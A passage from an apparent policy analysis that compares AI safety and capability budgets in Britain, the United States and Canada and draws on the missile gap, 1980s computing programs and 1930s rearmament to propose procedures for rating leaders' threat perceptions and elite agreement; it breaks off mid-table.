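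The center's spending is only part of the federal total. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also develops standards and measurements for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for academic research, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded work on protecting AI systems from deceptive inputs. Safety projects at these agencies are part of much larger programs, so an analyst has to go through those programs grant by grant. In 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems in a partnership with the private funder Open Philanthropy. To count such grants in an annual public total, the analyst would have to subtract any private share and spread the rest over the years of research it pays for.

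If the missing research came to about $70 million a year, it would bring the United States level with AISI's budget before the October increase. A government with so many research agencies could plausibly spend that much, so the comparison between the two testing bodies does not show that the American government as a whole spends less. Reaching the $730 million in the worked example, however, would take about $720 million a year in missing research, and research grants seem unlikely to total that much.

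The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program for using AI in science, accounts for more than $5 billion of capability spending. The testing center receives about 0.2 percent as much per year if that money covers one year, and about 1 percent if it covers five. Including the Pentagon's AI purchases would lower these ratios, while including safety research at NSF and DARPA would raise them.

The broad total for the United States is even harder to estimate. Federal agencies spend large sums on cyber security and biological defense, mostly against threats that predate modern AI. Counting all of this spending would make the United States appear to be the world's largest funder of AI safety, but leaving it out entirely would ignore the real protection it provides.

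### Canada and the rest

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a new AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. It also set aside C$2 billion over five years for computing capacity, 40 times as much. Later budgets may have changed these plans.

Elsewhere, the testing bodies are part of larger organizations, whose budgets would be a poor substitute for their own. The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission's digital department and promotes AI as well as enforcing rules on it, so only some of its staff belong in the narrow total. Japan's AI safety institute operates within a government technology agency, and South Korea's within a public research institute. China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions, some of which also build AI. For these four, the count should start with staff assigned to testing, the share of computing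 power used for testing, and safety grants from the main research funders. Their absence from the table below doesn't mean they spend nothing.

The table gives annual averages in each country's own currency. The ratios describe priorities and don't measure under-response. The denominators also differ, because Britain's includes training and support for companies, whereas the American one is a single science program.

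| Government and period | Narrow safety total per year | Broad safety total per year | Capability spending per year | Narrow total as share of capability | Source of safety figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2026/27 to 2029/30, before October 2026 | £60 million (AISI only) | not counted | £840 million | 7% | DSIT |
| Britain, same years, with the October package | £100 million | £180 million | £886 million (range £486 million to £1.16 billion) | 11% (range 9% to 21%) | DSIT, HM Treasury, Koopman |
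| United States, fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million (testing center only) | not counted | more than $5 billion (Genesis Mission only, treated as one year's money) | under 0.2% | Roll Call |
| Canada, five years from 2024-25 | C$10 million (institute only) | not counted | C$400 million (computing capacity only) | 2.5% | 2024 federal budget |

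## Judging how leaders see the rival and the hazard

A small safety budget may mean that leaders think the hazard is small, or that they are worried but divided or short of money. To tell which, an analyst needs evidence of their beliefs from sources other than the budget. The analyst should judge those beliefs against what a well-informed person could have thought at the time, because hindsight can make reasonable leaders look careless or hysterical.

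### Why beliefs drift away from the facts

William Wohlforth's *The Elusive Balance* (1993), which Rose also reviewed, argues that power shapes international politics largely through the perceptions of the people who decide for states. Power is hard to measure, so rivals can disagree about it in good faith. After 1945 the Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe, while the United States had the richest economy and the atomic bomb. Each could believe that its own strengths entitled it to more influence than the other would allow. Leaders may also change their view of the balance abruptly after a war or crisis, even though the underlying resources have changed only gradually.

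In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis used psychology to explain some of the ways leaders misjudge rivals. People fit new evidence to what they already believe, so their beliefs lag behind events. They can explain away contrary evidence that arrives a little at a time, but may change their minds if it arrives all at once. They also tend to see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is, and mistake accidents and confusion for a plan.

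In his chapter of the 2009 volume he edited with Taliaferro and Ripsman, Steven Lobell argues that a small group of senior officials, which he calls the foreign policy executive, judges threats from abroad. These officials look more at particular components of a rival's power, such as its navy or its industry, than at its total power. Domestic groups watch the components that affect them and press their own view of the danger. AI has many components, including chips, electricity, engineers, published models and military uses. A chip company and a general may each be right that China is catching up in the component they watch and still misjudge its overall position in AI.

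### Five hundred missiles, then four

The best-documented case of a mistaken rival threat began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. American analysts made their highest estimate of the future Soviet ICBM force that December, when they judged that the Soviets could have 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The figures below come mainly from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of declassified and published histories.

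| Estimate issued | Main figure for about mid-1961 | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Air Force 185 |
| August 1960 | between the military services' figures | Army and Navy about 50, Air Force about 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Army and Navy "a few", Air Force at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Air Force expected much faster growth |
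| **Actual number** | **4 launchers** | |

At a Moscow air show in 1955, American observers counted 28 long-range bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. By 1956 the official forecast was 500 bombers within four or five years, roughly the number that American studies suggested the Soviets would need to destroy their targets in the United States. CIA economists then undercut the forecast by reading the serial numbers on the planes' tails and working out that the factory built them in batches of five, not ten. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how, after Sputnik, Air Force analysts replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. They held on to their belief about Soviet intentions after losing the evidence for it, much as Jervis would expect.

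Assumptions about Soviet intentions also influenced the estimate of February 1960. The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* based its forecast partly on how many missiles Soviet planners would need. They would need 400 to 500 on launchers to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases in mid-1961. That would take a crash program, and the board saw no sign of one, so it forecast 140 to 200. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He believed that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, when they actually had 91.

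People also confused what the Soviets could do with what they probably would do. The 1957 figure was for a possible force, and the first estimate of a probable force came in February 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* attributes much of the scare to comparing the missiles the Soviets might build with those the United States planned to build. When officials switched to probable numbers, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why they had changed the yardstick.

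The analysts' hardest problem was interpreting the lack of evidence. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. A CIA analyst calculated that a large missile program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left traces. But American spy planes had covered only part of the country, and the estimators decided that they could not rule out undetected missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistaken belief in a large arsenal by boasting of mass production. According to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

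The American belief in a missile gap ended quickly once better evidence arrived. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. By September, photographs of one suspected site after another had shown no working missiles. But poor evidence alone does not explain the American mistake, because British analysts had worked from much the same raw intelligence and been closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

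### Who gained from the alarm

Each military service's estimates of Soviet missiles suited its budget. A large Soviet force was an argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would run. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures. Kaplan traces one leak from Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the Atlas missile, to Senator Stuart Symington, his former boss and a likely presidential candidate. Lanphier claimed that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington took him to see the agency's director, who stood by the lower count.

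John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. That October he said on television that the Soviets would lead in missiles in the early 1960s, although the first American ICBM had become operational in September 1959, before any Soviet one. The Arms Control Association notes that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to those he heard from Eisenhower's officials, but that the intelligence agencies had also given him estimates they later had to cut. Kennedy benefited from the gap but may well have believed in it, so a leader's motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for more evidence rather than proof of lying.

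The Sputnik crisis also depended on how influential Americans reacted to the satellite. According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, the furor took several days to build as opinion-makers worked out what Sputnik meant for national security. *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes the historian Yanek Mieczkowski's argument that most Americans did not panic. In his account, politicians and journalists created the crisis, some out of sincere fear and some because the president looked vulnerable, and scientists and defense companies saw a chance for more government money.

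### What Eisenhower refused and what he paid

A month after Sputnik, President Eisenhower received a secret report from the Gaither Committee, a panel he had asked to study civil defense. The committee went well beyond that subject, warning that the US bomber force might be almost defenseless by 1959. It recommended protecting the bombers and increasing the planned force of Atlas and Titan ICBMs from 80 to 600, at a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. Eisenhower told his advisers that they must "neither become panicked nor allow ourselves to be complacent". He thought that spending on this scale would damage the economy that defense depended on.

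Eisenhower had U-2 photographs suggesting that the Soviets were still testing missiles and had not prepared to deploy them, but he could not mention the photographs without exposing the flights. They were less conclusive than his admirers sometimes imply, because the planes never covered most of the places where missiles might have been. He was also restrained because American bombers could already devastate the Soviet Union, so a modest Soviet lead in missiles would not have decided a war. And he expected solid-fueled missiles to make the liquid-fueled Atlas and Titan obsolete, so buying 600 of them would have been wasteful.

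His resistance only partly succeeded. The National Security Council (1957) minutes for 14 November show the Pentagon preparing its next budget under a limit of $38 billion. Two months later, Eisenhower (1958), in *Annual Budget Message to the Congress*, put military spending for that budget year at $39.8 billion. The $1.8 billion difference is close to the $2 billion that *Eisenhower for Our Time* attributes to Sputnik, the Gaither report and the alleged gap. An increase of that size was about 5 percent of the military budget and less than half the annual cost of the committee's upper figure.

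An analyst should not assume that a shock caused everything that followed it. Eisenhower reported missile spending of $1.7 billion for fiscal 1956 and $3 billion for 1957, with estimates of $4.3 billion for 1958 and $5.3 billion for 1959. The fastest growth, 76 percent, came in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before Sputnik.

Space budgets grew far more. NASA's rose from $331 million in fiscal 1959 to $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, and all federal space spending rose from $785 million to almost $7 billion, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. More than four-fifths of the overall increase came after fiscal 1961, by which time the missile gap had been discredited and the United States was racing the Soviet Union to the moon, mainly for prestige. The Kennedy administration also later built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Correcting the estimate did not undo the commitments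 politicians had made while they believed it, or the interests that had formed around those commitments.

Some of this spending was arguably sensible. Few people knew about the U-2, and a country that might face either 4 missiles or 200 has reason to prepare for the larger number. Missile submarines were worth having in either case, and so was better science teaching, which Eisenhower also agreed to fund. The strongest example of overreaction is the Gaither Committee's 600 missiles, most of which would have countered a Soviet force that did not exist and would soon have needed replacing. The Corona satellite program, which Eisenhower approved in February 1958, was probably the best purchase of the period. It cost far less than a missile force and showed the government how large a force it needed. An AI testing body can similarly show a government how much safety investment the hazard requires.

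### Japan's computers and the Western reply

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The planned budget was reportedly $850 million. Japanese companies had already beaten American and European ones in televisions and were overtaking them in memory chips. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national response, and three Western programs followed.

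| Program | Period | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | a little over $400 million spent | working parallel computers, few buyers |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–1993 | about $1 billion | no machine intelligence, but advances in parallel computing, chips and speech recognition |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million public | good research and more collaboration, little commercial gain |
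| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU (a forerunner of the euro), half public | joint research and common standards, no recovery in computers |

The stated fears differed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the American program and promised Congress a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. British officials feared that their computer industry would not survive, and the European Commission worried about dependence on both Japan and the United States. *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the American program, shows that DARPA had its own reasons for wanting more computing research. Japan's project helped win support for a plan that some officials would have favored anyway.

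The argument that the United States overreacted rests on the failure of Japan's project to meet its own goals. Its specialized machines could not compete with ordinary workstations, which improved faster, and in 1992 the trade ministry offered the software to anyone who wanted it. The United States had spent more than twice as much as Japan to answer a threat that never came. Western observers had mistaken an uncertain research program for a national plan that was likely to work, which is the error Jervis describes.

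But the broader fear of Japanese industry was reasonable. Japan overtook the United States in semiconductors in the mid-1980s, and in 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's leading computer maker and a major participant in Alvey. Parallel computing and speech recognition were useful whatever Japan did. The three programs look like fair research investments that politicians justified with the wrong evidence. The evaluation of Alvey suggests a more specific failure, since good laboratories alone could not rescue companies that were weak at selling products.

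Officials gave the hazard little attention when they justified these programs. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, members of a group of concerned computer professionals, argued that the American program would lead the military to rely on unreliable machines in situations nobody could test in advance. They were outside the foreign policy executive, and DARPA went ahead with the program.

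### A procedure for AI

To apply these lessons to AI, an analyst should first name the officials whose beliefs matter, normally the head of government, the finance and security ministers, and the heads of the intelligence and technology agencies. The analyst then separately rates each official's view of the rival threat and of the hazard.

| Kind of evidence | For the rival threat | For the hazard |
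|---|---|---|
| Internal assessments, once public | intelligence estimates of rival models, chips and military uses | test results and incident reports that reached ministers |
| Formal plans | AI, defense and industrial strategies | national risk registers and emergency plans |
| Legal reasons | justifications for export controls | justifications for release rules or incident reporting |
| Numbers | size of the lead, in months | likelihood, scale of harm, or expected date |
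| Speeches and testimony | what happens if the rival wins | what happens if the technology fails or someone misuses it |

The analyst next uses estimates from people with little stake in the answer to establish what range was reasonable on that date. A belief within the range scores 0, one clearly below it −1, and one clearly above it +1. By this rule, the intelligence board's forecast of 350 to 450 Soviet launchers for mid-1963 scores 0 because nearly every agency that saw the evidence accepted a similar forecast, even though the true number was 91. The Air Force's forecast of 640 scores +1. If the reasonable range is very wide, as it is for the chance of an AI catastrophe, many beliefs will score 0 and perception will explain less. The analyst should accept this limit of the method instead of narrowing the range to get a result.

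The rating has to come before any look at the budget, so raters should use only documents that predate the spending decision and, ideally, should not know what the government spent.

Telling belief from rhetoric requires comparing what leaders say in different settings. Eisenhower's public reassurances matched what he told the National Security Council and wrote to a friend, so he probably meant them. Khrushchev's boasts did not match what he told his son. When private records are still closed, as they are for AI, testimony under questioning is more informative than a rally speech, and so is a statement that hurts the speaker's own side. A leader who accepts a loss, for example by blocking exports of chips that domestic companies want to sell, is more believable than one who only warns. When a leader's tone changes within a few months, as President Trump's did in 2026, analysts need to check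 whether new evidence arrived or only the audience changed.

A difference in how much proof a leader demands for each danger may reveal more about their priorities than any speech. During the missile gap, officials treated missing evidence as a reason to worry. A leader applies two standards if they assume that China has powerful secret models because nobody can rule it out, but want proof before believing that a model could escape human control.

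### What Americans and Chinese see in each other

American officials have trouble judging Chinese AI partly because they can't easily separate its civilian and military sides. In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) calls this low "distinguishability". Distinguishability depends on the technology, how far the state can direct private companies, and how closely civilian and military industry work together. As China's government tightened both connections, American officials found it harder to approve sales to civilian buyers while refusing military ones. In October 2022 they restricted advanced chips for the whole country. Kot cautions that the argument relies on a single case. If the argument is right, American fear can increase even when Chinese models haven't improved.

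As in 1960, estimates of the gap can depend on what the rival might be hiding. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, replied in effect that nobody knows, because China may have excellent models it has not released. He could be right, and American companies keep strong models private too. But speculation about hidden capabilities sets no upper limit on how strong a rival could be, so the analyst needs to record whether an official is describing capabilities the rival might have or ones it probably has.

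Chinese writers on military AI tend to see China as behind the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on the subject from 1988 to 2022, most of them by people at military institutes, universities and companies. Interest was minimal until 2015, then grew after the Pentagon announced a strategy to widen its technological lead and after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The writers admired American AI and wanted China to catch up, while many commentators in Washington thought China was already ahead. One officer at China's National Defense University warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up. Only a few writers warned against adopting it hastily. The sample probably exaggerates the enthusiasm, because people who write about military AI tend to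 believe in it, and public articles are not official policy.

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made China anxious about falling behind the United States and also afraid that chatbots would endanger the ruling party's ideology and its hold on power. The government responded to both fears by regulating generative AI at home while pushing to improve its own. A rule that stops a chatbot from criticizing the party addresses a danger that Chinese leaders take seriously, but it does little to prevent an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. The analyst should rate fear for the regime separately from concern about those hazards, or China will appear more worried about AI safety than it is.

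There is some evidence of wider concern. Qi (2025), a scholar at Peking University, notes in *超越二元论* (*Beyond Dualism*) that Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities. Qi also argues that China and the EU are more inclined than the United States to treat data and ethics problems as high risks. Xi's remark is good evidence that the hazard is an acceptable subject among China's leaders. Because state media published the remark, it is weaker evidence of how much they fear the hazard.

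### DeepSeek and the second Sputnik

According to Zeng, China's response to ChatGPT eventually alarmed the United States. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

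DeepSeek previewed R1 in November 2024 and released V3, the model underneath it, in December. Specialists paid attention, but the wider alarm began only two months after the preview, when the news coincided with a popular app and a falling stock market. Many people also misunderstood the figure of about $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for training V3, which covered the final training run but not the earlier research or the purchase of the chips. A reasonable observer should have concluded that the American lead was shorter than it had seemed and that export controls had not prevented China from building strong models, but not that China had taken the lead.

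Companies soon used the shock in their lobbying. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws. The claim about the lead was fair, and it also suited OpenAI's interests. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that Chinese leaders hear such arguments too. If American companies insist that the loser of the race will be permanently subjugated, Beijing has a reason to race harder, whether or not the companies believe it.

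R1's release also gave officials new information about the hazard. Anyone could download the model, run it without supervision and train away its safeguards, and no government could recall it. An official who considered the whole event would have raised their ratings of both the rival and the hazard, but the comparison with Sputnik drew attention only to the rival.

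## Judging whether elites agree

Officials can see a danger clearly and still spend little on it because the people who must approve a policy cannot agree on one. Schweller tries to explain such failures with his theory of underbalancing. He uses the term only when a state faces a dangerous aggressor that concessions will not satisfy, and when the state's own efforts are essential to stopping it. Applied to AI, the last condition would exclude Luxembourg, which could spend nothing on testing advanced models without making a disaster noticeably more likely, but not the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers.

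### Four conditions for an adequate response

Schweller's theory has four conditions, two of which concern elites. Elite consensus means that the people who decide policy agree that a danger exists, on what sort of problem it is, and on what to do about it. Elite cohesion means that they have no lasting divisions over party, religion, ideology or the competing interests of government departments. A state can have one without the other, since members of hostile parties may agree about a particular threat and a close-knit cabinet may agree to do nothing.

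Social cohesion is the solidarity of the wider population. People who feel loyal to one another are more willing to pay taxes or serve in the army for a common defense. The remaining condition is the vulnerability of the government or regime. If a government lacks legitimacy or could soon fall, citizens comply less readily with its demands, and its leaders may fear mobilizing people who could turn on them.

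Elite consensus and cohesion mainly affect a state's willingness to respond, while social cohesion and the government's vulnerability mainly affect its ability to obtain the resources. A rich country can find $10 million for a testing office, or even $1 billion, without straining its tax system, so as far as money is concerned, willingness probably matters more for AI safety.

Schweller arranges the conditions into five causal chains, each leading from a rising threat to a weak response. In the third, a divided society and a vulnerable regime together put the state at risk of breaking apart. He applies this chain to Brazil and Argentina, which did little to prepare against tiny Paraguay before the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870).

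Weak responses have different causes in his other examples. Between 1877 and 1898, French republicans resisted military spending partly because they feared it would help the Church and the royalists regain power. Herrington's *Review* of the book (2012) says France began to balance against Germany more effectively after 1898, once those groups had lost influence and the economy had begun to grow quickly. Stalin had no domestic rivals to obstruct him in 1941, but Schweller argues that leaders who badly want to avoid war tend to read the evidence in ways that make war look unlikely.

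The French republicans may have counterparts in AI policy. A politician could accept that advanced models are dangerous and still oppose a strong safety agency because they fear the other party would use it to control speech or protect favored companies.

Cohesion does not guarantee good judgment. Paraguay was unusually united, but its leader, Francisco Solano López, assumed Argentina was still as divided as in the 1850s. He went to war with both of his much larger neighbors and lost.

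### Britain's argument over rearmament

From 1919 the British government planned its military budgets on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years. The economist Duncan Weldon describes something of a cross-party consensus on low military spending in the 1920s in *The fourth arm of defence* (Engelsberg Ideas). Winston Churchill, chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister) from 1924 to 1929, wanted savings to pay for a cut in income tax. The head of the navy complained that Churchill had gone "economically mad" but could not overrule him. The government dropped the ten-year assumption in early 1932, in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. But the country was in a depression, and the cabinet added that the armed services should not take this as permission to spend more regardless of the economic situation.

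The table shows military spending as a percentage of gross national product. The British figures come from Peacock and Wiseman's *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) and the German ones from Populo (2019), a student journal.

| Year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 1934 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 1935 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 1936 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 1937 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 1938 | 8.9 | 17 |

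Other estimates for Britain are lower. Weldon, for example, gives 7.7 percent of GDP for the financial year 1938–39, while Peacock and Wiseman include civil defense and other costs outside the armed services. By either measure, Germany spent about twice as large a share of its economy on the military.

By 1935 British leaders were coming to see Nazi Germany as a serious threat, but they disagreed about how fast to rearm. *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (Tinline, 2026) describes one camp that dreaded war and economic ruin and another that dreaded defeat. Neville Chamberlain, chancellor until 1937 and then prime minister, raised military spending cautiously. Churchill wanted a Ministry of Supply with compulsory powers, and in July 1936 he suggested turning over as much as 30 percent of industrial capacity to arms. Chamberlain told his sister that following this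 advice would damage British trade for generations. The Labour opposition was also split. Hugh Dalton, a leading figure in the party, wanted to rearm against fascism abroad, while its leader, Clement Attlee, feared that militarism could bring fascism to Britain.

They also disagreed about allies. Churchill's supporters wanted a grand alliance with France and the Soviet Union, while a larger group preferred to negotiate with Germany. Schweller argues that British leaders put domestic stability ahead of security abroad. Alliances would have made domestic policy depend on foreign governments, and after the Depression voters wanted money spent on social programs. Chamberlain also stood to gain votes from a peaceful settlement.

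The Treasury had a more respectable argument for restraint, that economic strength was a "fourth arm of defence" alongside the army, navy and air force. British planners expected another long war like 1914–1918, in which the side with more money and industrial capacity would win. Britain might lose a short war if it rearmed too slowly, but rearming too quickly might use up its advantage in a long one. The Treasury worried less about the cost of borrowing than about shortages of workers and factories. It therefore "rationed" the services and examined the strategic value of their major purchases. Tinline credits this caution with helping to focus rearmament on air defense, including radar.

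The plans were still large. Crafts and Mills report in *Rearmament to the Rescue?* that in late 1935 the cabinet agreed on £1,075 million for 1936 to 1940. In February 1937 the government announced that it expected to spend at least £1,500 million over five years, of which it could borrow £400 million. Britain had spent an average of £112 million a year on defense from 1922 to 1934, according to official figures in Hansard (1948), the parliamentary record.

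Crafts and Mills also partly support the Treasury's worry. They estimate that each extra pound of government spending between the wars raised national output by only 30 to 80 pence, which implies that rearmament displaced some private activity. That displacement is much less serious than the lasting ruin Chamberlain predicted. Almost 12 percent of insured workers were unemployed in 1936, by Peacock and Wiseman's figures, so Britain had idle labor, even if too little of it had the right skills.

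Britain's leaders were less deadlocked over rearmament than Churchill's later fame suggests. The ministers who could have blocked a bigger program mostly agreed on limited rearmament, which was too little. Their fiercest critics could not force them to go further, because the government had a large majority in Parliament and Churchill held no office between 1929 and September 1939. The ministers' agreement may explain why policy changed so fast once they changed their minds. Within weeks of Hitler's invasion of what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the government had agreed to conscription and a Ministry of Supply.

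### Was Britain buying time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that the delay was mainly a strategy. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. These leaders believed that Germany had gained the military advantage by 1936, when it sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland, and that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. They used concessions to delay the war until then. If this is right, Britain was responding to the threat all along, and its low spending in the mid-1930s is weak evidence of underbalancing.

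The improvement in the year before the war supports their case. In September 1938 only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defense had the most modern aircraft. A year later the air force had 39 operational squadrons, 26 of them with modern fighters, and the chain of coastal radar stations was working. British factories were also building more military aircraft each month than German factories were.

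But much of this progress came in 1938 and 1939, after military needs had displaced the Treasury's economic approach. If the government wanted time to rearm, it is hard to see why it did not make fuller use of 1936 and 1937. One answer is that the later surge depended on designs and factories that took years to prepare. But Germany also used the time, and Britain lost a potential ally with a substantial army when Czechoslovakia fell. Chamberlain also doubted that war was imminent in his letter to his sister, which fits a deliberate strategy only if he expected war later. "Buying time" seems a fair description of what some officials intended and of part of what the delay achieved, but not a complete defense of the pace of rearmament.

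A single year's budget is not enough to show whether a government is delaying for a reason or failing to act. How it uses the delay is more informative. If ministers postpone rules on AI because they want better evidence about the hazard, they should be paying for the tests that would produce it. Postponing the rules while leaving the testing office short of money looks much more like under-response.

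### France rearmed but could not choose

French leaders were more deeply divided. Herrington, summarizing Schweller, mentions 35 changes of prime minister and describes three camps. Optimists thought Hitler was only posturing. Realists and pessimists both saw him as a danger but disagreed about the remedy. Realists believed only the threat of war would stop him, while pessimists would have let Germany have eastern Europe in the hope of peace in the west.

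Some French politicians also disagreed about which enemy was worse. When the Spanish Civil War began in 1936, Communists demanded help for the republic, while many conservatives would gladly have joined Hitler and Mussolini in helping the rebels, according to a Macmillan history textbook. Léon Blum, who led the left-wing Popular Front government, had to resign in June 1937.

Yet France did rearm. The Popular Front's 1936 program reached 40 billion francs with additions for ships and combat aircraft, and the government approved more military spending that December. The French government's history site Chemins de mémoire describes a plan to double the country's defensive potential over about four years. Frankenstein, in *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939*, finds that the military burden on the economy was exceptionally heavy, and that the state became a manufacturer and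 banker because private industry had plainly failed to deliver.

This counts against the simple claim that divided elites will not spend. Schweller's argument about France better explains its alliances, because the government could not settle on a side and build a reliable coalition. A divided government may find it easier to buy weapons, which several camps can support for different reasons, than to make a choice that defeats one camp. In AI policy, a divided government might similarly keep funding safety research even if it cannot agree on when companies may release a model.

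### When elite politics produces too much

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explains how bargaining among elites can lead a state to do more than any of them wanted. If several groups each want an expensive program that none can get approved alone, they can agree to support one another's programs, which is known as logrolling. Each group gets the full benefit of its own program but shares with the others the expense of all the programs and any hostility they arouse abroad.

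Snyder's best-known example is Germany before 1914. The navy and heavy industry got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners got tariffs on grain, which hurt Russian exporters, and the army got plans for a rapid offensive against France. These policies helped unite Britain, Russia and France against Germany. The coalition behind these policies justified them with what Snyder calls myths of empire, such as the belief that threats would make opponents back down, and some leaders came to believe them. He expects the problem to be worst where a few narrow interests hold most of the power. Democracy usually restrains it, because the voters who pay for the coalition's policies can remove it from office.

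A logroll over AI might bring a chip factory to one region, a data center to another and a new weapons program to the armed forces. Nobody involved would have to believe that the rival's progress justified the whole package. Safety could get a share too if a legislator demanded a testing program in return for a vote. But the future victims of an AI accident do not yet know who they are, so they cannot lobby for safety the way the chip factory's owner and workers can lobby for the factory.

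Leaders can also do too much by prolonging a conflict to win support for another policy. Christensen argues in *Useful Adversaries* (1996) that Truman and Mao both did this. In early 1947 Truman wanted aid for Greece and Turkey from a Congress intent on cutting the budget, and he soon wanted far more for western Europe. To win support, he described a worldwide struggle between free peoples and totalitarianism. This argument helped win the money, but it also made it difficult to abandon the Nationalists in the Chinese civil war, even though his officials considered them a lost cause. Christensen argues that continued American support for the Nationalists ruined the chance of a working relationship with the new Communist government and contributed to the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea.

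In 1958 Mao wanted enormous sacrifices from the population for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign for rapid industrialization, and he shelled islands under Nationalist control to create a sense of danger. In Christensen's theory, leaders are most likely to manufacture a conflict when public resistance to their policy is serious but can be overcome. If the public already agrees, leaders don't need a conflict, and if resistance is overwhelming, they may have to give up the policy.

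A vivid warning can be accurate. Tinline reports that in October 1936 British military planners deliberately set out their worst fears about a war with Germany in 1939, the year the war began. The danger in Christensen's cases was that the argument leaders used to win support committed them to a further conflict. A government that justified AI testing to its legislature as a way to beat China might get the money, then find it politically impossible to share its safety findings with Chinese researchers.

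### A coding procedure for AI safety

Critics complain that Schweller's theory lacks coding rules, so an analyst has to write some before looking at the cases. The analyst starts by choosing one decision, such as next year's testing budget or a law requiring tests before release, and listing the people and institutions that must agree to it. Political scientists call these veto players. An appropriation may need two chambers and a president, while an executive order needs only the president. The list should include anyone who can block the decision in practice, such as a finance minister or a party leader who controls which bills reach a vote, but not famous critics who lack that power, such as Churchill in 1936.

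Minnich, in *Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others?*, argues that the effect of vetoes depends on whether their holders work in a collective or a competitive setting. Two parties that share a cabinet have reasons to help each other govern, while a president and a hostile legislature may each gain from the other's failure. The analyst should therefore note the setting as well as count the vetoes.

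For each veto player, the analyst then records whether they consider the hazard serious, what remedy they favor and whether they put keeping ahead of the rival first. The answers lead to one of these ratings:

- **Agreement to act:** all the veto players consider the hazard serious and accept broadly the same remedy.
- **Agreement that little is needed:** all of them consider the hazard small, or consider existing measures sufficient.
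- **Split over the hazard:** some consider it serious and others do not.
- **Split over the remedy:** they agree that it is serious but disagree about, say, testing, liability or a licensing law.
- **Split over the rival:** they agree about the hazard, but some would accept more of it to stay ahead.

If elites are split in more than one way, the analyst should record each split. A split counts as elite fragmentation only if the same camps oppose each other repeatedly, for example over two consecutive budgets. This threshold is arbitrary, but it keeps the analyst from treating every disagreement as fragmentation.

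A safety budget can be tiny because veto players openly disagree or because they agree that little is needed. Evidence of whether they agree therefore has to come from how they reached the decision and from their earlier decisions.

| Evidence | Open disagreement | Agreement that little is needed |
|---|---|---|
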